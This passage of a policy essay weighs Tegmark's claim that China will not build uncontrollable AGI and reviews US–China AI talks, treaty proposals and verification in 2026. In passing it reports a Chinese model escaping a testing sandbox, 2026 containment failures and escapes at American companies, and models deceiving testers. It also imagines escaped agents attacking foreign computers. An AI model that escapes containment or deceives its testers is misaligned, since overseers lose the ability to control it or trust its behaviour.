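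The work of Chinese laboratories is harder to reconcile with Tegmark's argument. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's top state-funded AI institutes are exploring their own routes to AGI, so the government is paying for some of the work that Tegmark says it has reason to stop. According to jacquesthibs, the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is further along in this work than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

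jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI without really believing in superintelligence. There is a trace of the same attitude in the *People's Daily*. In January 2026, one of its commentators remarked that people talk about AGI with enthusiasm, before taking up superintelligence with Zeng Yi, in Peng and Zeng (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"). Anyone who expects a long or permanent gap between the two can oppose superintelligence and still build AGI.

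In September, Beijing also reacted badly when Amodei proposed slowing down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, also criticized the proposal. Only days earlier, it had reported, without apparent scorn, three Anthropic researchers' warnings that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates that article.

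Even a Chinese government terrified of losing control of AI could have rejected Amodei's terms, because they protected the American lead. We can therefore infer little from the rejection about Beijing's view of an even-handed slowdown, though Beijing didn't propose one in response.

Another objection is that China can issue warnings freely because it is behind. If Chinese companies can't yet build the most dangerous systems, officials give up nothing by calling them dangerous, and may gain something if Americans listen. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, came close to admitting that Chinese companies are behind. Thorbecke reports that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". On this view, concern about control won't restrain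 China until restraint means giving something up, and nobody knows what Beijing will do then.

Chinese developers may soon experience the risks themselves. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the limits of a testing sandbox. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, co-wrote a recent paper that describes the behaviour of agents as "untrustworthy".

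Finally, a government can want control and fail to keep it. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that Beijing takes technological risks too lightly, pursues its ambitions recklessly and manages crises badly, which makes an AI disaster in China more likely. The early weeks of COVID-19, when officials in Wuhan reprimanded doctors for warning colleagues, show how this might happen. An engineer who notices that a model is deceiving its testers has to report it, and each person up the chain has a reason to play it down. This argument is consistent with Tegmark's claim about what Chinese leaders want, but it makes their wishes a poor guarantee that they will keep control.

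The worst known failures of containment happened at American companies in 2026, so it is hard to treat this as a peculiarly Chinese weakness. Drexel and Kelley's point about secrecy still applies, because outsiders may never hear of a similar failure in China.

### Insisting on control and believing in it

Much of this evidence no longer looks contradictory if the Chinese government both insists that AI stay under human control and believes that competent officials can keep it there. A government with those views would publish warnings, write standards, order developers to install off switches, and still fund AGI, which is roughly what the Chinese government has done.

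Chinese policymakers "largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Writing in the Party press gives some idea of why. One of the essays in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), published by Red Flag Manuscripts, a journal on *Qiushi*'s website, describes AI as a tool of production with no will of its own. On this view, AI could malfunction but couldn't seize power from its owner. The essay's author dismisses talk of "digital life" and warns that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement.

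In a *Beijing Youth Daily* commentary, *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("Those most to be feared hold the 'deadly weapons'"), Yu (2026) treats fear of AI as a product of Western society. Yu thinks Americans are afraid because private companies control the technology and nobody can restrain them, whereas in China the state corrects any force that threatens society's basic welfare. Yu grants that some models have broken out of tests but says people still decide what to develop and release. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of reckless companies, but it doesn't address Tegmark's view that after a certain point those people would no longer be able to decide.

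Some Party writers take the fear of losing control of AI seriously. In July, Zhong (2026) discussed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident on *Qiushi*'s website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of losing control completely and wrote that more and more people consider the risk real. Zhong concluded that the answer was to speed up governance, which the Americans had neglected, and certainly not to refuse to develop AI. Meng drew a similar lesson from the same incident, writing that safety and development are never an either-or choice.

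How China treats open models is a useful test of what its officials believe. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall them or shut down other people's copies. A government that thought the next model might be uncontrollable would presumably stop such releases first. Chinese policy has generally supported them, and Meng argues that they make AI safer because more people can inspect the code. Version 2.0 of the safety framework discussed criminals retraining open models and defects spreading through them, but the only remedy it proposed was to assess those defects better. Sheehan and Singer find that remedy unsatisfying.

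### How far this supports Tegmark

The modest claim that Beijing does not want AGI it cannot control is very probably true. The evidence for it is now much stronger than Musk's story. TC260 has described a loss of control for three years running, in increasingly urgent terms and mainly for Chinese readers, and Xi himself has adopted the language of human control. Doubts about whether these statements are sincere don't weaken the claim much, since even a cynical government would prefer to stay in charge.

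The strong claim, that Beijing will therefore not build AGI, has little support and looks false as a description of Chinese policy at the end of 2026. No measure in this record stops a Chinese company from building AGI, and state institutes are trying to build it. TC260 ranks innovation first in the same document in which it worries about recursive self-improvement. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Since then, the rhetoric has changed much more than the practice.

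Tegmark's claim about China could become true if Chinese leaders came to share his first premise, that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it. They would then have the motive he has always attributed to them, along with considerable power over the companies involved. The *Qiushi* article suggests that the premise can at least appear in a high-level Party publication. A Chinese incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face would probably do more to spread the premise than any American argument, if witnesses reported it.

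## From separate national rules to a US–China agreement

If the US and Chinese governments both came to believe that nobody can control AGI yet, each could take Tegmark's first step without a treaty, by regulating its own companies for its own protection. Each government can seize documents and revoke licences at home, which no foreign inspector can do. Tegmark's last step requires a treaty because neither country can make law for the other, or for a third country that welcomes the companies they have turned away.

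An agreement would give each government some assurance that the other is also holding back. This matters most in a situation like Case B of the worked example, where each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. An agreement would also let the two governments jointly press third countries to stop AGI projects. If Washington tried to do this alone, the host government could turn to Beijing for chips and protection, and Beijing acting alone would face the same problem with Washington.

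A reader of *The Hopium Wars* asked Tegmark what would make him give up on cooperation and support the entente strategy. The reader imagined compelling evidence that Chinese leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible and had worse safety plans than the Americans, leaving the United States to either try to build it first or hope that China changed course. Tegmark didn't say what evidence would change his mind. He repeated that each country would hold back out of self-interest, with or without an agreement, and said they had not done so yet because their leaders still misunderstood what they stood to gain or lose. He blamed this misunderstanding on a disinformation campaign like those for tobacco and asbestos.

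This reply doesn't really answer the question. Leaders who misunderstand the payoffs may not see their mistake until it is too late, and the reader wanted to know what the United States should do in that case. The reply also makes Tegmark's view hard to test, because he can take any sign that Beijing is racing to mean that it hasn't understood the payoffs yet.

### Four proposals

*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in October 2024, follows a similar order to Tegmark's plan. Governments would first pass national laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create a treaty and international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing those laws. *A Narrow Path* also covers some routes to superintelligence, including AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment. Developers would need licences for large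 training runs.

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *TIME* the following month. Companies could continue their work for now, but their governments would promise to halt dangerous training if AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had come. A government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing, since it expects never to have to halt training. The treaty would be harder to carry out once the institutes had to announce that the point had come, because companies would have billions of dollars at stake. Some people would say that AI has already reached that point, given the escapes of 2026.

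The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference that Tegmark helped convene in April 2025. Its contributors, who included Chinese and American researchers, agreed on the need to study how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones, and monitor them and intervene after release, but they didn't ask anyone to stop building AI systems. They reasoned that rivals can share some of this research because it makes everyone safer without giving anyone much of an advantage.

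The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence did ask for that. Besides Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, its Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

| Proposal | What it would limit | When the limit would apply | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and some routes to it | At once, for 20 years | National licensing, then international institutions |
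| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training that risks loss of control | When safety institutes find the risk too high | Audits by the institutes |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Nothing | Never | No need |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | At once, until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | The signatories don't say |

Tegmark's AGI moratorium would go further than the statement he helped launch, since it would also cover human-level systems. The statement's supporters also have different long-term hopes. Zeng told the Sanders panel that nobody yet has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, but he described a future "symbiotic society" of people and a "super altruistic" superintelligence, according to the transcript in Pekingnology. Tegmark wants humans to stay in charge. Both can support the same prohibition now, but they might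 disagree about when to lift it.

### Checking a rival's compliance

A halt is much harder to verify than an agreement to share research, which leaves little to check. Large data centres are easy to find because they take up so much land and electricity, but a satellite can't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Inspectors would need access to the operator's records, or chips that report how they are being used, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing secrets. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit low enough to cover dangerous training this year may be too high next year.

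How good the inspections have to be depends on what each side thinks AGI is worth. In Case B, a country that races alone expects to score −55, so it has no reason to cheat if it trusts the other country to hold back. Inspections only have to reassure it that the other country is doing so. In Case C, where control is very likely, a country that races alone expects to score 42.5, so inspections have to deter it from cheating. Suppose the only penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing too, which leaves both with −10. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the chance of being caught in time is above about 81%. Heavier penalties would lower that figure.

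So fairly weak verification could be enough for governments that share Tegmark's pessimism about controlling AGI, but those that expect to control it would need very strong verification. Unfortunately, Beijing is currently closer to the second group, and Washington probably is too.

Tegmark replies that countries can work together without trust if they have a shared incentive, as Reagan and Gorbachev did. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman similarly says that a long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University happens in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". This is true, but Reagan and Gorbachev did not rely on shared incentives alone. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. Tegmark's domestic rules would help with inspections under an AI agreement, since a national register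 of large training runs and hardware purchases would contain much of what a foreign inspector would want to see.

### The Sanders panel and its critics

The reaction to the April 2026 panel shows how far such proposals are from the mainstream in Washington. According to Pekingnology, Fox News said Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance ...". The *Washington Post* called his hopes for cooperation on AI a dangerous fantasy in the headline of an editorial. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

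The *Post* said that Xue and Zeng had argued for involving the United Nations to create guardrails. This is a strange summary, because Xue mentioned the UN's scientific panel and dialogues only as examples of international efforts that were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Zeng mentioned the UN only to recall that he had once briefed its Security Council on AI.

Xue's proposals were modest. He wanted people to stop describing AI as a race between the United States and China, partly because a disruptive innovation could come from elsewhere. He suggested that the two countries look for "safe zones" where their interests overlap, and named safety as one, since "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Scientists could develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. He also wanted both countries to help poorer ones get access to AI. Zeng asked for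 independent scientists who speak without regard to commercial benefit, and for concrete, technically feasible measures. He saw no reason to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Neither offered a Chinese halt in exchange for an American one, or had the authority to.

Critics of talks with China worry that Beijing will use them to slow American companies down while Chinese companies catch up. China has a motive to do this because it is behind. But Tegmark's first step doesn't depend on anything China says, and joint research on testing methods wouldn't slow anyone down. The worry is much more serious for a halt, because a country that stops first can lose its lead to a rival that cheats. Beijing's attack on Amodei's slowdown plan is slight evidence against the worry, since a government that mainly wanted to slow America down might have welcomed the plan despite its terms.

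Krueger answered at the panel that nobody has really tried. He didn't believe the US government had ever gone to China to say that AI could kill everyone and to ask what both countries could do to stop it. If he is right, there is little evidence for confident predictions that China would refuse.

Bessent's objection conflicts with Tegmark's plan less than it seems. Tegmark also wants the United States to write its own standard first, and he expects other countries' rules to move closer to it later. An American standard could spread wherever foreign companies want American customers, but it would have less influence over Chinese companies that can sell at home and in countries that don't follow American rules. The United States also can't set a global standard for controlling AGI before it has one of its own.

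### What the two governments did in 2026

The two governments held one official dialogue on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new round of talks, calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI so far. It adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

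In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume official talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xiao, who works at a security research centre at Tsinghua, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. Chip export controls apparently played little part in the summit. An account from Fudan University reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called them "not a major topic of discussion", and that Trump at first said they had not come up.

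Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a more definite result. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The American version has the same content in different words. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. His administration uses it for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean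 the two governments are discussing superintelligence in Tegmark's sense.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed at the September talks to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). None of the eight items on China's own list includes this. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the meeting, presents it as something Xi said the two sides could do. According to the summary, Xi also said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". That last phrase sounds like a complaint about export controls and suggests that Beijing may want them eased in return for closer cooperation.

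The two accounts differed more in November. Trump and Xi met on the 19th at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to work out joint AI safety measures, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that people should take part in every military decision an AI system makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

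The state news agency Xinhua reported neither agreement in its story on the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026). In it, Xi calls for more coordination against AI's security risks and says AI must always remain under human control, while Trump calls for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Beijing may have left out the military understanding, but a commitment that only one side has announced offers little reassurance. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the commitment would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

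In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected global AI regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts thought the new restrictions could strain the fragile détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

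The May dialogue and the September channel belong to the third of Tegmark's four steps, cooperation between the two countries. But he expected regulators to reach that step by comparing their existing national rules, and neither country has a binding standard that would stop an uncontrollable AGI. The military understanding comes closest to his second step, in which armed forces use AI that their commanders can control. It limits what an AI system may decide in war, but not what a company may build. Nothing in the three summits matches the first or fourth step.

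The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could explain what had happened. But officials would use the channel only after something had gone wrong, and it doesn't require any company to test a model or delay a training run. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

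In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing mechanism that draws on lessons from the two countries' existing talks on military safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and of practical use to both sides. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important starting point.

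In the same article, Scott Singer said that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models sufficiently. Tegmark could take some encouragement from this, because if Chinese officials mean it, an American safety standard would address their concern as well as protect Americans. But they may only be criticizing the United States for having the strongest models and so few rules for them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unresolved issue.
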